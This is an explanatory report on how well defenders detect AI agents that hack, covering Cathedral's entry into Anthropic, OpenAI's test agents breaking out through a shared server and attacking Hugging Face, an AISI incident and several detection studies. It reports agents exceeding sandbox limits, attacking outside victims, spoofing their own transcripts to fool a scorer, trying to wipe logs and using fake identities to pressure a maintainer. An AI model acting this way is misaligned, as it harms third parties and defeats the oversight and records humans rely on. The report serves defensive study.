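### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup named Cathedral broke into Anthropic itself. Former members of the US government's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier. According to Washington Post reporting summarized in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral said its agents had exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used, and had reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and workplace chat messages on Slack in less than 12 hours.

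Anthropic confirmed the entry but said Cathedral had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that these systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. According to Anthropic, the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the files that make up a trained model).

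An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported the break-in, and that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. The spokesperson gave no times and did not say whether staff recognized a break-in from the alerts or only understood them once Cathedral came forward. If Anthropic acted on the alerts, it responded far faster than most victims of human intruders, but still after the agents had reached confidential data.

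Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so the case is closer to a red-team exercise than to a real attack. The program may also have made the activity easier to dismiss, because a company that invites people to test its systems must expect alerts from those tests.

The companies disagree about what the break-in meant. In its draft report, Cathedral described the break-in as a wake-up call for American companies and said weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the program's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Both have commercial reasons for their versions, since Cathedral sells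 AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Post and thought the problems were significant. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies struggle with this.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12 hours probably cover only the route that worked. Hardening had protected Anthropic's own software, but the agents got in through a supplier's product, as the SolarWinds intruders had. The failed attempts should have given defenders a good chance to notice the agents, but Anthropic has not said whether those attempts caused any of the alerts.

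### What an AI company can detect

When an attacker uses a hosted model, the company providing it has a record that no victim has. The prompts may describe the plan, the targets and the stolen passwords. The record can begin before the attacker touches the victim's network, and the attacker can't delete it by breaking into that network. The provider can also connect attacks on different organizations, as Anthropic could with GTG-1002's 30 targets, each of which could see at most its own part of the campaign.

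The provider can also refuse a request or close an account. SC Media reports that in the Mexican campaign, Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, but the attacker got around this by claiming to be doing authorized security research. A refused request can be a useful warning if someone follows it up, even if the attacker later finds a wording that works.

Axelsson's base-rate problem applies here too, because security professionals use AI for the same tasks as attackers and presumably far outnumber them. False alarms may also be harder to resolve. FireEye could settle its alert by asking an employee about a phone. If an AI company asks a customer about a suspicious scan, the customer may lie about working for a client, and the company would have to contact the supposed client to find out.

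Privacy can also limit this layer. Some business customers want the AI company to keep none of their data, but then investigators have no old conversations to search after an alert. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced in September 2026 that combines this arrangement with automatic monitoring for misuse.

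Providers' record of detection is mixed so far. After GTG-1002, Anthropic said it had expanded its detection and improved its software for flagging malicious use. The Mexican campaign began the following month and ran until mid-February. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. Anthropic may have noticed some of the activity earlier but evidently did not stop the campaign in time to prevent the thefts. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found that several criminal operations had relied on Claude Code in campaigns lasting weeks.

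Anthropic catches many other groups, and its misuse report of September 2026 covered more than 30. But the report leaves out anyone the company missed, just as incident statistics leave out undetected intrusions.

### Several models, or a private one

Attackers can weaken this layer by dividing their work among several AI companies. Suppose a company recognizes an attack once it has seen 500 related tasks from the same customer. If an attacker needs 2,000 tasks and sends them all to one company, that company recognizes the attack a quarter of the way through. If the attacker sends 400 tasks to each of five companies, none of them recognizes it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that attackers are already spreading their work across models and systems, and that there may be no single observer with enough data to detect them.

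The attacker in the Mexican case used two companies' models, but this did little to hide the attack. Claude carried out most of the intrusion, while OpenAI's models analyzed the collected data. Gambit's Curtis Simpson told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports listing which internal targets to attack next and which passwords to use. Either company could have found strong evidence of a crime in its own records. To hide an attack this way, an attacker would have to give each model only tasks that look harmless and combine the results elsewhere.

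Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool warning signs. This could restore some of the overall view, but the companies would have to recognize when different accounts belong to the same attacker and agree on how much customer data to share.

An exchange would not help when the attacker runs an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and use on their own computers. No AI company receives the prompts, so none can flag them or close the attacker's account. Attackers who do this may have to accept a weaker model and pay for the hardware, which is probably why some still use hosted models despite the risk of being noticed. An attack run on a private model would look to the victim like any other intrusion, and investigators might never learn that an AI had carried it out. AI companies may therefore be able to notice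 a smaller share of attacks than the known cases suggest.

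## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took nine days to realize its agents had done it. OpenAI's records of the attack include the agents' written reasoning.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without some of the models' usual safeguards because it wanted to measure their full ability. An unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, also took part.

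Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and apart from the other agents. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from a shared server running a program called Artifactory. They used this server to exchange messages and reach the internet. The two protections looked separate but failed together because both depended on the same server. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this bad design and points out that engineers normally build a sandbox assuming that someone will eventually break out of it.

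### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff or monitoring tools noticed something wrong on four occasions between late May and July 19.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed and how it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Exchanged notes on the shared server and reached the internet through it | A team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access |
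| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| July 7 | Went back to work on a rebuilt server | OpenAI restarted the tests |
| July 8–13 | Set up a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | No reported alert |
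| July 19 | Took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC; responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

The message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training exercise could not find a file its task required and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. Two weeks later, an OpenAI team saw some of this activity. The company does not say whom the team told or whether anyone followed up.

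On June 27, four of the five steps to detection worked, at least in part. The agents scanned the network, a monitoring tool recorded the scan and raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI doesn't explain this decision. Scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability, just as a faulty controller was the obvious explanation for the first shutdown at Petro Rabigh. Nearly every suspicious signal from such a test has an innocent cause, so Axelsson's base-rate problem is especially severe. But the responders also knew that the agents were using a server in a way nobody had intended, and that this gave them a route into the network.

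The agents had gained administrator rights on the server a day earlier and kept them for another eight days. Then their heavy use made the server fail. Responders investigating the outage found an account that nobody at OpenAI had authorized, along with added programs that let the agents run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

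They repaired the server without finding out why so many agents were using it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents either did not yet know about the message board or did not understand its significance. Other employees had seen it in May and again in June. The federal agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise had failed in a similar way.

The repair held for less than two days. The rebuilt server went online early on July 6, and the first attempts to reach the internet through it failed. Just after midnight on July 8, an agent succeeded by another route. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages in folder names on the server. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got around them through the server. The blocked attempt could have served as a warning, but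 OpenAI reports no alert from it.

OpenAI reports no alerts between July 7 and July 19, although the agents were more active than ever. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by the end of July 13. If each had carried an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of detection, the chance that all of them would go unnoticed would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The server kept the messages, but apparently no rule or person checked for messages in a list of folder names.

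The alert on July 19 was instead about unusual use of accounts connected with the server. Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. During that time, the agents took control of a machine that their test environment ran on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no attempt to use those credentials to stop the tool from detecting the agents' activity. During the cleanup, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

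OpenAI has since tightened its rules for alerts raised by software that reads the models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. If the same rule had applied to the alert on July 19, the tests would have stopped at about 13:00, before an agent read the secrets at 14:43. The rule might have mattered even more on June 27, when the alert was correct but the staff on call saw no reason to stop.

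### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on July 27, 2026, reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports about 17,600 recovered actions. The daily figures below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

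| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Taking over an outside system as a base for the attack |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's systems and spreading |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data until Hugging Face cut off access |

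Hugging Face had a chance to notice only some of these actions. The agents took about 4,900 of them before entering its production systems, which run its live service. Much of that early work took place on the outside system, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. Hugging Face learned of many actions only because it retrieved the agents' logs from that system while fighting the intrusion.

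The agents got in by uploading malicious datasets, which Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. The first server leaked internal information at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, and an agent ran its first command inside Hugging Face's systems at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI later found that the agents had run code on 41 production machines.

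Several of Hugging Face's layers picked up signs of this, including software that watches running programs and the system that collects the logs. According to noze, nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have or put them together in time. Compounding a small risk per action is a poor way to estimate such a delay. At the 2% risk of detection per action used earlier and Saturday's average pace, the agents would have had an even chance of being detected within seven minutes, but they stayed for about two and a half days.

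The weekend probably delayed the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, reports that the agents moved through the network over the previous weekend and that the intrusion was detected "earlier this week." The company has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Before the change, such a signal could presumably wait until Monday. The Illinois supercomputing center similarly made fewer discoveries on weekends.

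AI software eventually detected the attack. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security data, and the company says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This seems to conflict with the later account, in which the main failure was a lack of correlation. The two accounts can both be true if the system connected the signals late, or if nobody read the result right away. Either way, several layers had each produced a weak signal, and the signals revealed the attack only when combined. Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms the system raises, so it is hard to say how well it would work elsewhere.

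Some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and encoded much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had stolen, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding key. The agents also sent commands through ordinary public websites and Hugging Face's own datasets, so a filter that blocks addresses with a bad reputation would not have stopped those commands.

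Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. The refusals came after Hugging Face had detected the attack, so they delayed only the analysis.

The agents also resisted eviction, changing routes and rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The Barracuda spies had also replaced access they were losing, but they had probably prepared for discovery, whereas the agents may have treated a closed path as another obstacle in a difficult task. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on Monday by cutting network access, and the last recovered action dates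 from 14:14 UTC.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion quickly by the usual standards. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims who found the intruder themselves took a median of nine days to do so. But the agents had downloaded a private test dataset by Sunday evening and four private code repositories by early Monday, so the detection came too late to prevent the theft.

The defenders' work only partly explains why the damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests, and had not altered any public models. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had made every destructive request to the cloud systems as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The attack was also weakening before Hugging Face ended it. Many agents, including all the central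 coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped working around the start of July 12, and the investigators do not know why.

### One intruder, two investigations

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, it did not know which AI model had carried out the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer worried about its own data, and had not yet connected the attack with its tests.

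On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's shared server.

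OpenAI had its agents' messages and reasoning, and Hugging Face had the traces of the agents' break-in. OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect the two if the agents had not stored stolen credentials where its responders could search. The early investigators of the SolarWinds back door also had difficulty connecting the evidence.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analyzed the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning.

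OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents on the board had tasks that seemed impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into the target program. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about the test and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. So they looked for ways to fool or alter the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Hugging Face had thought the agents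 wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more credible because they had access to the agents' reasoning.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

Fear of this imaginary check also led the agents to tamper with records. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in changing the account of their own actions. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain commands disguised this way. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small trials of this kind.

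In the cases OpenAI saw, the agents always said they tampered to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The agents discussed their deceptions openly in their written reasoning and made no apparent effort to disguise it. The steps they took to set up a disguise were also visible in the transcripts, so a person who read a transcript from the beginning would probably have noticed the disguise.

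The two accounts disagree about how far the tampering got. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs shown to its scorers and monitors, while Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI keeps other logs that the agents did not reach. Defenders who rely on such transcripts would need to know which account is right.

The agents' reasoning was so open that software reading it might have caught them early. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some models, but mostly when its employees used them for programming, and much less in research tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. Even after an alert, staff would still have had to decide, as they did on June 27, whether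 agents misbehaving in a hacking test were a reason to stop it.

### What the investigators could not see

Nobody outside OpenAI has examined why its staff let the test continue in June. The company's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded its safeguards, its handling of the incident, the events in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Public information about OpenAI's four warnings therefore comes almost entirely from the company, though it had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings. OpenAI's admission that earlier signals could have led to an earlier response is believable because it reflects poorly on the company.

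Wijk and colleagues had access to most, but not all, of the relevant transcripts and messages. The transcripts were so long that AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, had to do much of the reading. They could not question the research model that did most of the attacking. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes.

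The biggest uncertainty is how much the agents hid successfully. Well-disguised commands are hard to find, so the investigators cannot rule out that they missed more serious cases. Some agents also tried to trigger resets that would have wiped recent entries from their transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that this worked before July 14, but a successful reset might have erased the evidence that it happened. They did not study the following days, when the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems.

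Hugging Face faced a similar limit, since it could reconstruct only the actions it recovered. But it based its conclusion that the agents changed nothing important on more than the agents' own logs. It also compared its published software with the expected versions and found no differences.

### Ignored warnings

Horatau sees the incident as a major failure of security operations and considers the models' abilities less important. The timeline from May to early July supports this view. Different people at OpenAI saw the message board, the forbidden internet access and the takeover of the server, and any of these could have led the company to suspend the tests. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes a series of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. If the company had stopped the test on June 27 and investigated the message board, the attack two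 weeks later would probably not have happened.

The delay also gave the models time to learn. OpenAI was training the research model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and some agents earned rewards by exploiting weaknesses in their environment. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. The Triton intruders had similarly used the weeks after an unexplained shutdown to improve their methods.

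From July 8 to 13, however, OpenAI's staff had no alert to act on, so inaction cannot explain those five days. A protection blocked one agent, the server recorded tens of thousands of messages, and agents gave themselves administrator rights again, all without anyone noticing. This time the failure was at the third step, raising an alert, rather than the last, acting in time. Even the discovery on July 5 owed much to luck, since the agents had overloaded the server by accident.

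The layers made the agents easy to notice some of the time. Hugging Face's layers did better than OpenAI's during those days, perhaps because the agents had to move through unfamiliar systems at Hugging Face, while at OpenAI they could do much of their work on a server they were supposed to use.

Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

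### Agents with little to hide

These agents were also easier to notice than most spies. They left notes in plain language on a shared server, scanned the network and crashed a service. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune. Failed attempts tend to stand out because systems often record refused requests and errors. Volt Typhoon's operators, by contrast, did little and tried to pass for ordinary staff.

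The agents concealed some of their activity at Hugging Face. They encoded their traffic, sent commands through public websites and spent part of the last day cleaning up. Hugging Face also had to separate their real impact from what it called "decoy activity". Some of this may have had other purposes. Encoding kept strangers from reading the stolen data that the agents stored in public places, and public websites let them send commands without a server of their own. OpenAI found some evidence, though little, of attempts to evade human reviewers, but that finding concerns its own reviewers more than Hugging Face's security staff.

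OpenAI's layered defenses missed five days of intense activity by agents that made little effort to hide from its staff. An intruder who tried to hide would probably have been at least as hard to catch with the same defenses. The detections are weaker evidence than the misses, because such an intruder could have skipped the network scan and put less load on the server. Likewise, the provocations in CISA's exercises are stronger evidence where defenders missed them than where they detected them.

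Hugging Face detected the agents by combining signals, even though the agents had disguised some of their traffic. This is the best evidence here for layered defense. But the agents were also working extremely fast, and it is much less certain that the same signals would have revealed them if they had taken only a few dozen actions a day over several months.

A decoy's success would have depended less on how fast the agents moved. On the morning of Friday, July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform, checked them and posted them on the message board. If Hugging Face had planted a fake credential among them, the first attempt to use it could have raised an alert before the weekend began, about 19 hours before the agents got anything out of its production servers. OpenAI says it is now adding deception-based tripwires.

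## AI agents in test networks: how much noise they make

OpenAI's agents were easy to notice at times, but one incident cannot show whether AI agents generally make more noise than human attackers. Researchers could test this by giving agents and people the same network and counting the alerts each group set off. Most tests so far have instead measured how far an agent gets.

### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

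The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing the whole simulation.

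These results show that a model can carry out a long intrusion without human help. They do not show whether anyone would have noticed, because the network had no defenders or detection software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Counting the suspicious steps afterward would not resolve this uncertainty, because without a penalty the model had no reason to avoid making noise.

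Failed attempts also raise an agent's risk of detection. If each action carried an independent 2% risk, an agent that completed the 32 steps with one action each would have a 48% chance of being detected. An agent that needed ten attempts per step would take 320 actions and have a 99.8% chance. So a more skilled agent may be quieter because it fails less often.

In April, AISI said it planned to build test networks with active monitoring, endpoint detection and defenders who respond during an attack. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* still described its networks as lacking active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for triggering alerts.

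Other tests have come closer to measuring detection. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models against a network that it describes as defended. It used traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors to check how far each model got, so the network clearly recorded much of what the models did. But the score measures progress through the attack, not how often the sensors raised an alert. Stealth can also be hard to test because some models refuse to help with it. OpenAI's general model declined Booz Allen's request for a stealthy attack, while a version tuned for security work complied.

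AISI also tested AI agents on a copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the original. The most capable models combined several flaws to reach other users' data. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of the aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. AISI gives no count of alerts, so the test does not yield a detection rate, but it does show that one layer can flag agent activity that another misses.

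### Five hacking groups, imitated

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) told attacking agents to work slowly, hide their traces and blend in with normal traffic. The agents still scanned for open services and guessed passwords, which set off many alerts, and an AI defender easily detected them. The researchers think their test probably overestimates how well defenders would do against a real attacker.

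Much of the same team then studied detection in more detail in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). AI agents imitated five known hacking groups: three Russian or Chinese spy groups, a Russian military group known for sabotage, and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each agent received a description of its group's goals and habits and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that stronger ones have since overtaken. It attacked either a company network of about 20 machines or a military-themed one of about 15. The defender, another AI agent running on either Opus 4.6 or the much smaller alias2-mini, had 30 minutes to prepare. The attacker then had about five and a half hours. Testing every combination of group, network and defender took 20 runs.

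To score stealth, the researchers measured the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first sign of detection, and noted what triggered the detection.

| Network | Defender | Minutes to detection | Attacker never detected | No usable time | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 21, 30, 49, 121 | 1 run | 0 | 2 to 8 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 8, 35, 120 | 2 runs | 0 | 6 to 12 |
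| Military | Opus 4.6 | 10, 14, 23, 35, 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 | 1 run | 3 runs | 0, but 2 in one run after the defender had stopped |

The median time to detection in the study's 17 usable runs was 35 minutes, if the four undetected attackers are ranked as the slowest. The study's table lists those four, but its text mentions only three. Network scans and failed password guesses usually triggered detection, whichever group the agent was imitating. Agents imitating Russia's foreign intelligence service, which stayed hidden for months in the SolarWinds campaign, were detected after 16 minutes to two hours.

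The time limit may explain much of this noise. Volt Typhoon's operators could wait for office hours and spend weeks reading login records, but an agent with an afternoon to take over a network cannot. The scoring may also make detection look faster than it was. Balassone and colleagues count an alert, a response or a log entry as a sign of detection, but logging is only the second of the five steps to detection. The defender was also assigned to find an attacker, whereas most real analysts reasonably assume at first that an alert is false.

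A noisy attack could still go unnoticed. In one run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses and the defender never noticed. Early detection did not always limit the damage, either. The defender that noticed its attacker fastest, after eight minutes, went on to lose 12 machines, including its own. The attackers took over machines in all ten runs on the company network, while barriers between parts of the military network held them back even when the defender saw nothing. Changing preset passwords before the attack also helped more than anything the defenders did during it.

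The agents were quietest when they used the defenders' own software. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, they found a preset password for Velociraptor, a program defenders use to examine and control computers remotely, and sent their commands through it. This looked like ordinary administration to a network monitor. One agent imitating Lazarus took control of the whole network this way in 84 minutes without being detected. None of the group descriptions had suggested the method. The agents probably chose it because it was easy, not because it was quiet, but it hid them as well as borrowed tools hid Volt Typhoon.

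Balassone and colleagues conclude that no agent used traditional evasion techniques, such as disguising its traffic. But they also list sabotage of the monitoring software in at least two runs, so the agents did not entirely ignore detection. The team includes developers of the attack system and of alias2-mini, and all the attackers ran on one model, so agents built by others may behave differently.

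*Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found a similar lack of restraint in an unrelated setting. A small AI model told to discreetly sabotage a robot team set off 10 to 12 extra alarms per session, while a near-optimal scripted strategy did comparable damage with at most 1.4.

### Decoys beside the path and on it

A fake password should easily catch an agent that tries every password it finds, unless the agent already has a working route and so has no reason to explore. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on a simulated web service that stored records. In the first trial, one page leaked a working key, and several decoys were placed elsewhere. In both runs that had decoys, the agent read the leaked key, took the records within six requests and never touched a decoy.

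Ghifiardi then put a decoy where the leak had been and ran three versions of the service 20 times each, with a different small model as the attacker.

| Version | Runs in which the agent stole the records | Runs in which the service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed | 0 | 0 |
| Leak replaced by a fake key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft, with or without the fake key. Adding the fake key also made it possible to detect the agent, which closing the leak alone did not. But the instructions told the agent where to look for a key and where to use it, so the 19 detections show what this model does with a fake key and don't measure how often an agent would find one in a large network.

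The professional hackers in the Tularosa experiment all touched decoys too, but half the machines in the networks they attacked were fake, so we can't tell from the two results whether people or agents are easier to trap.

Companies' own AI agents may make decoys less reliable. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but tried the fake one instead, and the service cut it off. If a company ran 500 agents and each had a 1% chance per month of trying a fake key, it would get five false alarms a month on average. A security team could easily check that many, but it could no longer assume that every decoy alert was an attack. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to reverse, such as blocking the agent for 15 minutes.

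More capable agents may learn to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI attack tool that correctly identified common decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions listed telltale signs, and in 19% when they did not. But *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognized. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tested credentials they had found in a public dataset, so small models are not the only ones that try whatever they find.

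Some decoys work because a language model reads everything it receives. Since late 2024, researchers have hidden in decoys instructions that a person would ignore but an AI might follow, revealing that it is an AI. According to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly train their models to resist such instructions, so this advantage may not last. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* proposes a decoy that depends less on fooling the attacker for long. Once the system identifies an attacker, it sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where even a successful attack does no harm.

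### Three days in July

In July 2026, AISI had an unplanned test of its monitoring while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

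In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer, a person with no connection to the test, refused. When the submission was publicly challenged, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

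The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its actions within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

AISI recognized the behavior and responded quickly once alerted, but the alert came up to three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, and says such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. The agents' actions were recorded throughout, as they had been at OpenAI.

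How the alert came about modestly supports layered defense. A restriction on one site led the agent to take a detour, which a separate layer on AISI's side detected. But an agent that had reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might not have triggered this alert. The defense against the malicious code itself was a careful person, and AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

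The edited posts look like an attempt to escape notice, but the agent's intent is unclear. AISI found mixed evidence on whether it understood that the people and projects were real. The agents did not try to break out of their isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. These may not be the first cases, and AISI is now checking earlier tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed.

### Are people quieter?

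*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) comes closest to directly comparing how much noise AI agents and people make. Lin, Jones and colleagues asked ten security professionals and several AI systems to find weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. But they compared skill and did not measure detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. A count of those actions for each participant would have helped show whether the AI systems were noisier than the people.

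All the human participants began by scanning the network with automated tools, and some got in with default or weak passwords, so these noisy methods are not unique to AI. ARTEMIS worked in much the same way but followed several leads at once, with about three sub-agents active on average and eight at the peak, so it probably produced more traffic per hour than a person. It also reported some failed logins as successes, but a server can still record these as failures.

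An agent can make more noise than a person by taking more actions, even if each action is no more likely to be detected. Suppose each action carries an independent 0.1% risk of detection. A person who takes 100 actions in a day has about a 10% chance of being detected, and an agent that takes 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The agent could lower its risk to the person's level by taking only 100 actions, provided it could still reach its goal.

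Researchers have compared people and agents on the same network for skill, but not for stealth. They have measured how quickly defenders detect agents and how long human red teams escape notice, but under very different conditions. For example, the 35 minutes in the imitation study isn't comparable to the five months that CISA's team spent undetected in a federal agency, because CISA's team had months to work and faced defenders who did not know about the exercise, while the agents had one afternoon and faced a defender that was waiting for them. A fair test would give people and agents the same network, goal, deadline and defenders, tell both to avoid notice, and count alerts per action as well as in total.

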